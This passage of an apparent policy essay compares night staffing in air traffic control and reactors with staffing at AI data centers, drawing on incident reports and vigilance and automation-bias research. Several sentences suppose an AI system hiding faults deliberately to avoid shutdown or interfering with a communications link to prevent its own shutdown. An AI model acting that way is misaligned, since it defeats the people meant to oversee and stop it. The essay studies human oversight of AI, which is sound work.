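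Pilots also share the passengers' risk. Except in a case like Germanwings, a pilot who notices something wrong has to deal with it to stay safe. A data center technician might be safe in the building while a system running there harmed people thousands of miles away.

International standards make it harder for one country to relax the two-pilot rule alone. European law also requires two pilots on jet airliners and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long-haul airlines need permission to fly in other countries, so an airline that wanted to fly with one pilot would have to persuade several governments to allow it. AI companies can often serve customers abroad without keeping machines there, so they could put a data center wherever the staffing rule was weakest.

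Finally, pilots are organized and hard to replace. They noticed the proposals early, had representatives in the consultations and could make the subject politically awkward for a regulator. Because the rule protected their jobs, they had a reason to defend it even during long periods when nothing went wrong. Night staff at a data center, especially if they worked for several contractors, might have no union able to do this.

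## Night staffing in air traffic towers

US law requires two pilots in an airliner, but the FAA sets its own policies on how many controllers work in the towers it runs. In early 2011, it staffed many towers with a single controller on the midnight shift. That spring, several controllers fell asleep or stopped answering calls.

### The silent tower at Reagan National

Just after midnight on March 23, 2011, the crew of an American Airlines flight called the tower at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, and got no answer. A supervisor was working there alone. Controllers at the regional radar center, who guide aircraft until the tower takes over, phoned him repeatedly but couldn't reach him. The crew broke off the approach, circled back and landed while announcing their position by radio, as pilots do at an airport with no tower. A United Airlines flight then landed the same way. The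 tower answered at 12:28 a.m., after about 24 minutes.

The radar controller remembered that a controller had locked himself out of the same tower in 2007 and that aircraft had landed without him, so he suggested that the pilots land without the tower. His supervisor told investigators that he had no training in what to do if a major tower went silent. He suspected faulty equipment, because it seemed too early in the shift for anyone to be asleep. When he got through, the man in the tower told him that they had been there the whole time.

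The Reagan National controller later admitted to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, that he had fallen asleep. He was working his fourth consecutive overnight shift, according to AIN's *Controller at Reagan National Fell Asleep On Duty*. The NTSB attributed the incident to lack of sleep, fatigue from successive midnight shifts, and the FAA's scheduling practices, according to Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary OPS11IA401*. The FAA could suspend the controller, but his replacement would have worked under the same scheduling rules.

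### A second controller at 27 towers

The next day, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood ordered a second controller for Reagan National's night shift. John Mica, chairman of the House transportation committee, called this "a typical bureaucratic response", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should snoozing controller at Reagan airport have had backup?*. He argued that few flights arrived at night and that controllers would be more useful at busy times. The president of the controllers' union called one-person shifts unsafe, and a former FAA lawyer compared the second controller to the second pilot in a cockpit.

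On April 13 a controller at Reno, Nevada, fell asleep while a medical flight carrying a patient was trying to land. He was out of contact for about 16 minutes, and the pilot landed safely while talking to regional controllers. The government immediately added a second controller to the midnight shift at 27 towers that had only one.

The Department of Transportation's announcement, *The FAA Announces Additional Staffing at 27 Control Towers*, also described two incidents at towers that already had more than one controller on duty. At Boeing Field in Seattle, a controller fell asleep on a morning shift while two colleagues handled arriving and departing aircraft. He already faced discipline for falling asleep twice on an early evening shift in January. In Lubbock, Texas, the FAA suspended two controllers who failed to hand over a departing flight to the regional center during a midnight shift.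 The center also needed several attempts to reach them about an arriving flight.

The incident at Boeing Field supports the case for extra staff, because two other people were awake to direct traffic. But they did not keep their colleague awake, and having two controllers at Lubbock did not ensure a prompt answer.

The added controllers also had little to do. MPR News' *FAA to add air traffic controllers with nothing to do* reported that Reno had four arrivals between midnight and 6 a.m. on the day of the incident, and suggested that the added controller's main job was to keep the other one awake. Splitting so little work could leave both controllers bored.

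By 2013 the FAA had added a second night controller at 30 facilities for about $1.9 million a year, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Controller Scheduling Practices Can Impact Human Fatigue* (2013). The cost was only about $63,000 per facility, mainly because the FAA extended the hours of controllers it already employed. The agency thus addressed controller fatigue partly through longer hours, much as Peach Bottom had filled its shifts with overtime.

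The inspector general suggested considering shorter hours at quiet towers. Most of the 30 facilities averaged fewer than two takeoffs or landings an hour between midnight and 6 a.m., and the FAA estimated that cutting their night service could save up to $11 million a year. Aircraft could still use the airports by following the procedures the two airline crews had used at Reagan National.

### Schedules and naps

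Many controllers worked two evening shifts, two day shifts and a midnight shift, each starting less than 24 hours after the one before started. This schedule fit five shifts into 88 hours, compared with 104 for an ordinary working week, and left more than three days off afterwards. Controllers liked the long break, but they could have only eight hours between the last two shifts to travel home, sleep and travel back.

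In April 2011 the FAA raised the minimum time off between shifts from eight hours to nine. It also stopped controllers from switching to an unscheduled midnight shift after a day off and told managers to work more nights, according to AIN's *Controller Scheduling Changed To Curb Fatigue* (2011). The agency later limited the nine-hour rule to the time before a day shift. In a sample of 32,814 shifts in 2012, the inspector general found 279 that broke this rule and 102 that broke the older eight-hour minimum, mostly by less than 15 minutes.

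Compliance was therefore fairly good, but the FAA had no measure of whether the new schedules made controllers less tired. Some managers told the inspector general that controllers still came in early to avoid road traffic and then waited until their nine-hour rest period ended. In April 2024 the FAA ordered a longer minimum rest of 10 hours before any shift and 12 hours before a midnight shift (FAA 2024).

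The harder dispute was over naps. A working group of FAA and union representatives had recommended letting controllers sleep for up to two hours during night shifts. The group briefed the head of the FAA in January 2011, two months before the Reagan National incident, according to MPR News' *FAA falls short on plan to aid fatigued workers* (2011). Good evidence supported the recommendation. In a 2000 experiment, FAA and Army researchers found that 45-minute and two-hour naps both significantly limited the decline in performance during a midnight shift.

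LaHood refused, saying, "On my watch, controllers will not be paid to take naps" (Associated Press, 2011). In July the FAA and the union agreed to a policy that banned sleeping while performing assigned duties but allowed breaks on the midnight shift if staffing and workload permitted (Wood, 2011, *FAA and NATCA reach agreement on fatigue recommendations*).

The policy left unclear whether controllers could sleep on breaks, which could last up to two and a half hours. Under the FAA's previous order, supervisors could not permit sleep "while on duty", but the new one referred to periods when "duties are assigned". When the inspector general asked, some managers said that sleeping on breaks was explicitly allowed, while others were unsure. The ambiguity may have suited officials who had publicly ruled out paid naps, but it left the decision to each manager.

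Letting controllers nap during night shifts would probably make them more alert when they returned to work. But with only two on duty, one would work alone while the other slept, and the tower would lose the cross-check that the second controller is there to provide.

### Überlingen

At the air traffic control center in Zurich, two controllers shared the night shift. When traffic dropped, one went to rest in a lounge too far away to hear a call from the control room. Management knew about the practice and tolerated it.

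On the night of July 1, 2002, one of the two controllers on duty at the Zurich center left shortly after 11 p.m. local time. Technicians were working on the center's systems, so the visual alarm for possible collisions was off and the main telephone line was out of service. When a delayed airliner approached Friedrichshafen, a small airport that Zurich also handled, the remaining controller had to move back and forth between two screens about ten feet apart. The backup telephone failed when he tried to call the airport.

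Meanwhile, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, Germany. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to phone Zurich. Less than a minute before the collision, the Zurich controller told the passenger jet to descend. The jet's automatic collision-avoidance system then issued a command to climb, but its pilots followed the controller. The cargo plane's pilots followed their own system's command to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

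The German investigators' report, published on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, found no reason to doubt the controller's general competence. It compared the accident with a 2001 incident in which he misjudged the distance between two aircraft. He was working alone both times, so no other controller could catch the mistake. The investigators listed two staffing failures among the systemic causes, according to the summary in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Management had not ensured that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night, and it had accepted the practice of letting one controller rest. The investigators also blamed confusing rules about how pilots should respond to the collision-avoidance system.

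A headcount at the start of the shift would have shown both controllers present. The one who stayed could have phoned his colleague, but he thought he could cope. The investigators considered this understandable given what he knew. By the time he understood the danger, it was too late for his colleague to return and help.

### Lexington

On August 27, 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 lined up on the wrong runway before dawn at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and the aircraft crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board (NTSB, 2007). The only controller on duty had cleared the flight to take off from the correct runway and then turned away. He was handling both the tower and the radar, and had slept two hours in the previous 24.

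The FAA had told managers a year earlier that towers like Lexington's should have two controllers at night, one for each job. It gave this guidance only verbally, after an error by a lone controller in North Carolina. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of Staffing at FAA's Combined Radar Approach Control and Tower* (2007) found that managers had misunderstood the guidance and applied it inconsistently. The auditors examined 2,100 midnight shifts at 15 facilities and found only one controller on 234 of them, or 11.1 percent. More than half of those shifts were at Duluth, Minnesota, which had a lone controller on 133 of the 140 nights sampled.

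Scheduling two people did not guarantee that both were working. According to the logs at several facilities, the pair routinely combined all the jobs into one and took turns doing it while the other took a break, which was close to the arrangement in Zurich.

A second controller probably would not have prevented the Lexington crash. NTSB staff concluded that this controller would have been downstairs at the radar screen, unable to see the runway, according to Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007). The union disagreed and asked the board to add understaffing as a contributing factor, Claims Journal (2008) reported. The staff's argument seems stronger if the second controller would have stayed at the radar, but the controller in the tower would then have had one less reason to look away from the runway.

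### A policy that yields

Lexington's tower manager wrote nine months before the crash that staffing "rarely allows for a second controller" on the midnight shift. A study found that full overnight staffing would require $135,000 in overtime, but the budget was $17,000, according to Insurance Journal (2007). The FAA said the plan had also stalled because it would have required reclassifying the airspace.

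After the crash, the FAA put its guidance in writing. Managers had to keep tower and radar work separate "to the maximum extent possible", except in emergencies or unforeseen circumstances, but could combine the jobs for short breaks when traffic was very light. The written order was clearer than a phone call, but a manager short of staff could still argue that separating the jobs was not possible that night.

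If one of two controllers calls in sick at 9 p.m., a binding minimum requires the manager to find a replacement or close the tower, while a policy that allows exceptions lets the other controller work alone. After the Lexington crash, a source told the Sun Journal that the FAA usually kept the airport open when someone was sick or on vacation, and that its mandate was "only as good as the staffing levels at that particular tower".

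A binding minimum may require overtime, and it can also cause harm by forcing a tower to close. Aircraft already on their way must then divert or land without the tower's help. An airline that is missing a pilot before departure has an easier choice, because the aircraft is still on the ground.

The FAA also has a conflict of interest that the NRC does not, because it sets the staffing policy for its towers, employs the controllers and has to keep traffic moving. When a tower is short of controllers, the FAA has to enforce its policy against itself, whereas the NRC can enforce its rule against a power company, which bears the cost of being short of reactor operators.

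### The January 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The tower had fewer controllers than the FAA's staffing target. But a supervisor and four controllers were in the tower that night, and the NTSB found that this was enough and complied with FAA directives.

At the time of the midair collision near DCA, one controller in the tower was handling both airplanes and helicopters. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress that the board did not attribute this to a staff shortage (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The supervisor had people available to separate the two positions but had not done so.

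About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for seven airplanes and five helicopters. If the two positions had been staffed separately, a colleague would have handled the helicopters. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and had thought of asking for help, but then a helicopter left the area. His assistant was writing down helicopter movements when the conflict alarm sounded.

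The tower's procedures listed hours when the helicopter position should normally be separate, but the supervisor could combine it with another position after considering staffing, weather and traffic. The tower had to record the reason until June 2024, when it dropped that requirement. Investigators could not determine why someone had combined the positions earlier that day.

Some controllers preferred the combined position because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague, which is a reasonable argument on a quiet evening. The NTSB concluded that traffic that night was too heavy and complex to combine the positions, and that the helicopter might have received a better warning if they had been separate. The board was right to say only "might", because the collision had many causes. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists the FAA's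 placement of the helicopter route among them.

The supervisor was supposed to notice when the controller needed help. He told investigators that there had been only one helicopter at a time. He had been supervising for over two hours without a break, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. The union contract limits controllers to two hours without a break but does not cover supervisors. The NTSB recommended that the FAA limit supervisors' time on duty too.

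The tower therefore had enough people on paper, and none of them was asleep. But they divided the work badly, and the person with authority to change this did not recognize the problem. A rule for AI facilities could fail the same way if it required several technicians on site but let a supervisor make one of them responsible for every alarm.

### Remote towers

A remote tower moves the controller's job to another building, where screens show live pictures from cameras at the airport. Airports in Sweden and Britain already work this way. The controller stays on duty, but nobody needs to be in a tower beside the runway.

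Moving a controller out of the tower takes away less than moving an operator off a reactor site would, because tower controllers work mainly by watching and talking. At Reagan National in 2011, the regional radar controller took over part of the job from miles away by tuning a radio to the tower's frequency. But without cameras, he could not see whether the runway was clear. When the second airliner arrived, he assumed that the first had left the runway, partly because he could hear its pilots talking to maintenance staff about their gate.

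Putting controllers from several airports in one room could also help with night staffing. A colleague might notice that someone had fallen asleep, and a qualified spare controller could cover for anyone sick or resting. These advantages would disappear if managers used the move to give each controller several airports. That would be another form of combined position, and two quiet airports can become busy at the same time.

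A remote controller also depends on the cameras and communications link. The Karlsruhe controllers saw the Überlingen collision coming but could not reach the one person who could act on their warning. If the link to an airport fails, pilots can still land by sight without a tower. But if the staff who could shut down an AI system worked only from a distant center, a failed link could leave nobody able to do it, and a system that could interfere with the link could prevent its own shutdown.

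## Experiments on people who monitor reliable machines

Many of the reactor operators, pilots and controllers in the earlier cases missed trouble because they were asleep, distracted or overloaded. People who are awake and trying hard also miss things when they watch a machine that rarely goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, and their experiments show roughly when it happens and what helps.

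### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). He devised a test that imitated the tedious job. A pointer moved around a blank white face one step every second, occasionally skipping a step, and volunteers had to report each skip.

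Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in every 100 movements. Some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell steeply around the half-hour mark and stayed low for the rest of the watch, but it recovered fully in volunteers who took the break.

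Mackworth also tried to make people more alert. He told one group that a second display would show an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour, and that they should expect more signals then. This made no difference. Another group waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. They improved sharply after the call, though waiting for it had made them worse overall.

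*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a phone call, a break or feedback on performance reduced the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. Interrupting people may therefore have helped more than encouraging them. A manager who responds to a missed alarm with a memo urging operators to pay attention is unlikely to achieve much.

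A watcher can miss a signal because she can no longer tell it from normal activity, or because she has become reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the signals and the harmless events in standard deviations. Researchers can calculate it from the share of signals a person reports (hits) and the share of harmless events she reports by mistake (false alarms):

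d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a watcher starts her shift catching 80 percent of signals and raising false alarms on 10 percent of harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. Two hours later she catches only 60 percent of signals. If her false-alarm rate has fallen to 3 percent, d′ is still about 2.1, so she can tell signals from harmless events as well as before but reports a signal only when she is surer. If her false-alarm rate is still 10 percent, d′ has dropped to about 1.5, and she has become worse at telling them apart.

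Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers usually become more cautious or less sensitive. Broadbent and Gregory found more caution, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found less sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while because they look away, daydream or doze. Growing caution would be a particular worry in a building where a false alarm costs a lot of money, because the watcher would see something odd and not report it.

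### When the machine does the watching

In most modern plants, an automated system monitors for trouble, and a person is supposed to notice if it fails. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes people were much worse at noticing such failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. But when monitoring the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

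Mackworth's volunteers got worse at monitoring when they had nothing else to do, while Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only when people had other tasks. A monitoring job is therefore hard to design. A technician on a night shift could easily have both problems, with hours of quiet followed by a repair that takes her attention off the screen.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and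 that the gauges and map were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3 percent), while those with it missed 2.44 (41 percent). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Psychologists call missing an unannounced event an *omission error* and following a wrong instruction a *commission error*. Both result from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system.

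But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An employer who looked only at the average would sensibly keep the aid. The students who had it did worse mainly on the few events where it failed, and those events are the main reason to have a person there.

These students relied on the aid even though they thought it missed some events. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

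In another study, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and then dismissing them. If so, putting independent evidence beside the computer's recommendation might help. But choosing on a questionnaire is much easier than choosing during a busy shift.

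### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people who monitor automated systems are poorly prepared to take over from them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator also gets less practice. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual even though lack of practice has weakened her skills.

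Like manual skill, knowledge fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that their replacements would lack this experience. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm after hours of inactivity has to make decisions without that preparation.

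Checking the machine's decisions may be even harder. If a company uses a computer because it can consider more factors, and faster, than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A supervisor can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and a technician supervising an AI system that makes thousands of decisions an hour would face the same difficulty.

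Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. She was writing about industrial controllers, which hide faults by accident, but an AI system acting to avoid a shutdown might hide them deliberately.

Bainbridge's argument has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* describes how technology became faster and more reliable while the same problems persisted. It also identifies a newer problem in cloud computing, where cheap computing power lets developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism by arguing that the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can make problems worse. For example, Bainbridge had noticed that companies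 train operators to follow instructions and then depend on them to improvise intelligently when the instructions don't cover a situation.

### Adding a second watcher

The FAA responded to sleeping controllers by adding a second controller, and simple arithmetic seems to support this. If two watchers each miss 30 percent of events, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3).

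The benefit shrinks if they tend to fail together, as the crews at Peach Bottom did, or if each watches less carefully because the other is there. If each person misses a share *p* of events, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the pair misses:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same events. The table shows the share of events that both people would miss.

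| Each person misses | Unrelated misses (r = 0) | Partly shared (r = 0.5) | Always the same (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 20% | 30% |
| 45% | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 60% |

If a person watching alone misses 30 percent of events, and relying on a partner raises each person's misses to 60 percent, the pair misses at least 36 percent, which is more than one person would miss alone. If the two people's misses are independent, the pair does worse than one person alone once each partner misses more than about 55 percent.

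Doubling is a reasonable assumption. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Psychologists call this tendency to make less effort in a group *social loafing*.

Skitka's team also compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone, and the crews did no better. The automated aid again failed to announce six events, and participants missed an average of 1.85 of them, or 31 percent. If people working alone missed about that many, two people watching independently would both have missed the same event only about 10 percent of the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in the published version that crews were also as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions.

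The second student in each pair watched only part of the time, because she also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only her partner could press the buttons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company should not assume that adding a colleague with other duties helps, but weaker evidence about someone whose only job is to watch. It also doesn't undermine the case for a second pilot who can take over when the first collapses, because a collapse is fairly easy to notice, whereas both people may miss an event that the alarm system has missed.

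### Training, experience and accountability

The same experiment tested whether training helps. Students told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

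None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. One likely reason is that a missing alarm gives people no cue to look, whereas a wrong instruction at least reminds them to check something. Even the best-trained group followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that practice or training cannot easily overcome either problem. Skitka's results give slightly more reason to think training helps, but only with commission errors.

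Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. Their attempts to make some pilots more accountable had no significant effect, which is a reason to doubt that threatening staff with penalties would make them watch more carefully. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this difference emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also sometimes remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, so investigators should be careful about relying on a crew's memory of what the instruments showed.

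The laboratory percentages probably don't apply directly to trained staff, who know their equipment, have more at stake and can improve with practice. At a 1961 symposium that Klein and Feltmate describe, one participant reported that people made more correct detections and fewer false alarms from one day to the next.

But real work can also be harder than an experiment. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, and Skitka's aid failed 12 times in just over an hour. A data center technician might wait years for a serious event, on shifts that last much longer than either test.

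### What might keep people watching

Mackworth's results support rotation most clearly. If watchers alternated half an hour on and half an hour off, keeping one fresh person at a screen would take two people per shift, or ten across five rotating crews. Keeping two there would take 20, as many as the NRC's staffing table implies for a single large reactor. Shorter interruptions would be cheaper. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and slow reactions.

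Another option is to plant test signals. At some airports, baggage X-ray machines insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag, then tell the screener whether she caught it. Vigilance research gives some reason to expect this to help, because feedback can reduce the decline in detection. Test signals also make targets more common. In an experiment that varied the share of displays containing a target from 2 to 36 percent, as targets became more common, people reported more of them but also raised more false alarms.

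Planted signals would also let an inspector measure how many events the night crew notices, which a duty roster doesn't show. They would be harder to design for AI than for airport security, where staff know roughly what a gun looks like, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system might misbehave. Watchers could become very good at spotting the planted examples and still miss something new. If nearly every alarm turned out to be a test, they might also wait for confirmation before acting on a real one.

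Bainbridge warned against a related idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. She preferred to let them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice if that was impractical. Nobody can do an AI model's calculations by hand, so the closest equivalent might be to have staff review a sample of the system's actions before they see any automated verdict, and regularly shut down some of the machines. The reviews would probably matter more than the shutdowns, given that airline pilots retain manual skills better than the thinking skills that flying requires.

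Active tasks help only if they involve the thing that needs watching. Companies have long required operators to keep logs so that they stay attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even relevant work can become numbing. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts who investigate large numbers of alerts, most of them false positives. They are busy, but the job is monotonous and requires long periods of close attention. An analyst who monitored an AI model's behavior might have much the same job.

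### Laws that require human oversight

These findings cast doubt on laws that treat a human supervisor as a safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, goes further. He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that rules for government algorithms require of them, and that their presence makes flawed algorithms seem more acceptable. He would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

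Green is right that lawmakers should not assume oversight works. But his argument is mainly about algorithms that help officials make decisions about people, whereas a night crew guards against rare emergencies, where an imperfect watcher can still be valuable. The students in Skitka's first experiment caught 59 percent of the events their aid failed to announce, all of which would have gone unnoticed without a human monitor.

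## Who runs a hyperscale data center

Cloud and internet companies run their largest services from hyperscale data centers, some of which cover hundreds of acres. The operating company largely decides how many people work at each site. Most published staffing figures are forecasts made while the company is seeking local support or a tax break.

### Abilene and Richland Parish

Crusoe, a data center developer, is building a campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI as part of OpenAI's Stargate project. In January 2025 the developers guaranteed 57 permanent jobs there, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), although a Crusoe spokesperson expected more than 100. The Texas Observer reported a promise of 357 jobs. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) forecast nearly 1,700 jobs on site, including a nearby expansion. Oracle's representatives gave a figure of 1,000 in Texas Standard's *Officials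 say data centers can boost local economies*.

The highest of these numbers is about 30 times the lowest, partly because the plans cover different areas. The rest of the difference probably reflects the purpose of each number. A company will guarantee only what it is sure to deliver, but a forecast helps it win a town's support.

Construction takes far more people. Oracle put the number of construction jobs at Abilene at 9,000, or nine for every long-term job it expects.

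Planned investment in Meta's data center site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has risen fivefold, while the expected number of permanent jobs has roughly doubled. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana* described a $10 billion data center with at least 500 permanent jobs and 5,000 construction workers at peak. Meta has since committed more than $50 billion, and the agency's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* projects about 1,000 permanent jobs and 7,500 construction jobs at peak. The finished campus would have 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about one permanent employee for every 5 megawatts.

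Staffing at existing sites suggests that the forecasts may be too high. In a report published in 2024, Microsoft said it employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers and expected to have 791 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. Quartz (2026) expects even the largest new projects to keep a few hundred permanent staff. However, Pitcock (2026), writing for Oracle in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, says the company's AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people as they grow. A few hundred to a thousand is a reasonable range for a very large campus.

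Richland Parish also has something close to a staffing rule, though its purpose is economic. KPEL 96.5 reports that under a tax agreement for the project's second phase, Meta gets a 60 percent property tax break by 2032 if it creates 300 permanent jobs, and 80 percent if it creates 500. The jobs must pay at least 150 percent of the state's average salary. This gives Meta a strong reason to employ 500 people, but the terms as reported cover only the number of jobs and their pay, so Meta could meet them with a single guard on site at night.

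### Roles and shifts

Meta's *One Year In* (2025) lists electricians, heating and cooling specialists, server and network technicians, safety and security staff, and engineers among the permanent jobs at Richland Parish. Oracle's list for its own sites is similar and adds workers who receive shipments and order parts.

Facilities staff look after the building's power and cooling. Hardware staff install, test and repair the servers and network equipment. Security staff control who comes in. A hardware technician may know how to replace a failed server but not how to isolate the power supply to the room, and a guard may not know how to do either.

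Contractors do much of the physical work. *Data center staff on-site* (Ascierto, 2021) explains that even before the pandemic, most on-site technicians did little major preventive maintenance and instead escorted the outside firms that did it. Ascierto worked for Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators. At one extremely large site she describes, generalist technicians work 12-hour shifts to run the building and handle emergencies. A separate eight-hour day shift has more engineers, who handle customers' projects. The people who know the equipment best are therefore mostly there during the day.

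Twelve-hour shifts are less common across the industry. In Uptime Institute's *Operators struggle to retain staff and fill vacant positions* (2024), 73 percent of operators reported typical shifts of eight to ten hours, but nearly a third said they frequently extended shifts by two hours or more. Operators also relied increasingly on contractors to cover shortages. Of the employees who had left in the past year, 41 percent had been with the company for less than two years. Junior and mid-level operations staff were the most likely to leave, and they are also the most likely to be on duty at night. With this much turnover, crews have little time to learn what is normal at their site.

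Job forecasts do not show how many people work at night, but the number can be roughly estimated. If 400 of the 1,000 people at Richland Parish worked rotating shifts in five crews, as reactor operators do, about 80, including guards, would be on site on an average night in a complex of nearly 10 million square feet.

### What the minimum of one or two is for

Uptime Institute recommends at least one to two qualified operators on site at all hours for data centers that need its two highest ratings, Tier III or Tier IV. Van Loo (2015) explains in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations* that automatic equipment may correct a single fault, but single faults often lead to others, and an emergency can get much worse while an operator is driving to the site.

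The operators keep the machines running. They walk around the building, watch the alarms, operate equipment and escort visitors. In Google's *Join our team*, a technician at one of the company's data centers says, "We're here 24/7 for the rare times when things go wrong." By "wrong" he means a failure of power or cooling. His usual duties would not require him to act if an AI system were misbehaving on machines that were working normally.

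Even for this narrower job, the number of people on site can be misleading. Van Loo describes a data center with two to three people on every shift, more than Uptime Institute usually sees. Only two people on its entire staff were qualified to operate and maintain the equipment, and the rest had other main jobs. When someone found a problem on a round, the site had to call in help. Another had highly qualified people but too few of them, and they showed signs of fatigue from overtime. A third had no technicians on shift, and its security guards watched the alarms and phoned for help.

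The first of these sites would satisfy a rule requiring two people to be present, and so would the third if it had two guards. Uptime Institute's assessments suggest that such problems are more common than a shortage of staff. The institute found too few staff at 7 percent of the data centers it assessed, inadequate qualifications at twice as many, and poor organization at even more.

Van Loo also reports how sites avoided incidents, using a confidential database that Uptime Institute's members contribute to. Spare equipment prevented the incident in 38 percent of cases, and staff prevented it in 42 percent, through proper maintenance or by spotting trouble early. Uptime Institute sells training and staffing assessments, so it has an interest in showing that qualified staff are valuable, and the figures are more than a decade old. But they describe problems that people on site caught, which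 is better evidence than an opinion survey.

### Remote centers, software and hands

A building management system collects readings from sensors around a data center and controls equipment such as pumps, fans and chillers. Staff can watch the readings from a remote operations center. Ascierto describes companies that share technicians and engineers among several data centers instead of keeping a full team at each. She expected managers to become more comfortable without round-the-clock staff on site and to rely more on people on call.

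More operators would trust AI to analyze data than to control equipment. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 71 percent said they would let an adequately trained AI system analyze sensor data or decide which alarms matter most. Only 31 percent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16 percent would let it automatically reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment.

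That order makes sense if the main danger is software breaking something. It is less reassuring if the people on site may have to stop an AI system. Software that sorts alarms controls nothing directly but strongly influences what a night crew looks at. In the same survey, 55 percent of respondents would also let AI write operating procedures, which staff are supposed to follow.

Someone still has to replace failed servers and cables, repair pumps, test generators and take deliveries. Large cloud companies reduce this work through *fail in place*, which *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes as letting equipment fail and replacing or repairing it later. A site can then save up repairs for a day shift or a visiting contractor. Ascierto also expected more equipment to come in modules that a worker could swap with little training.

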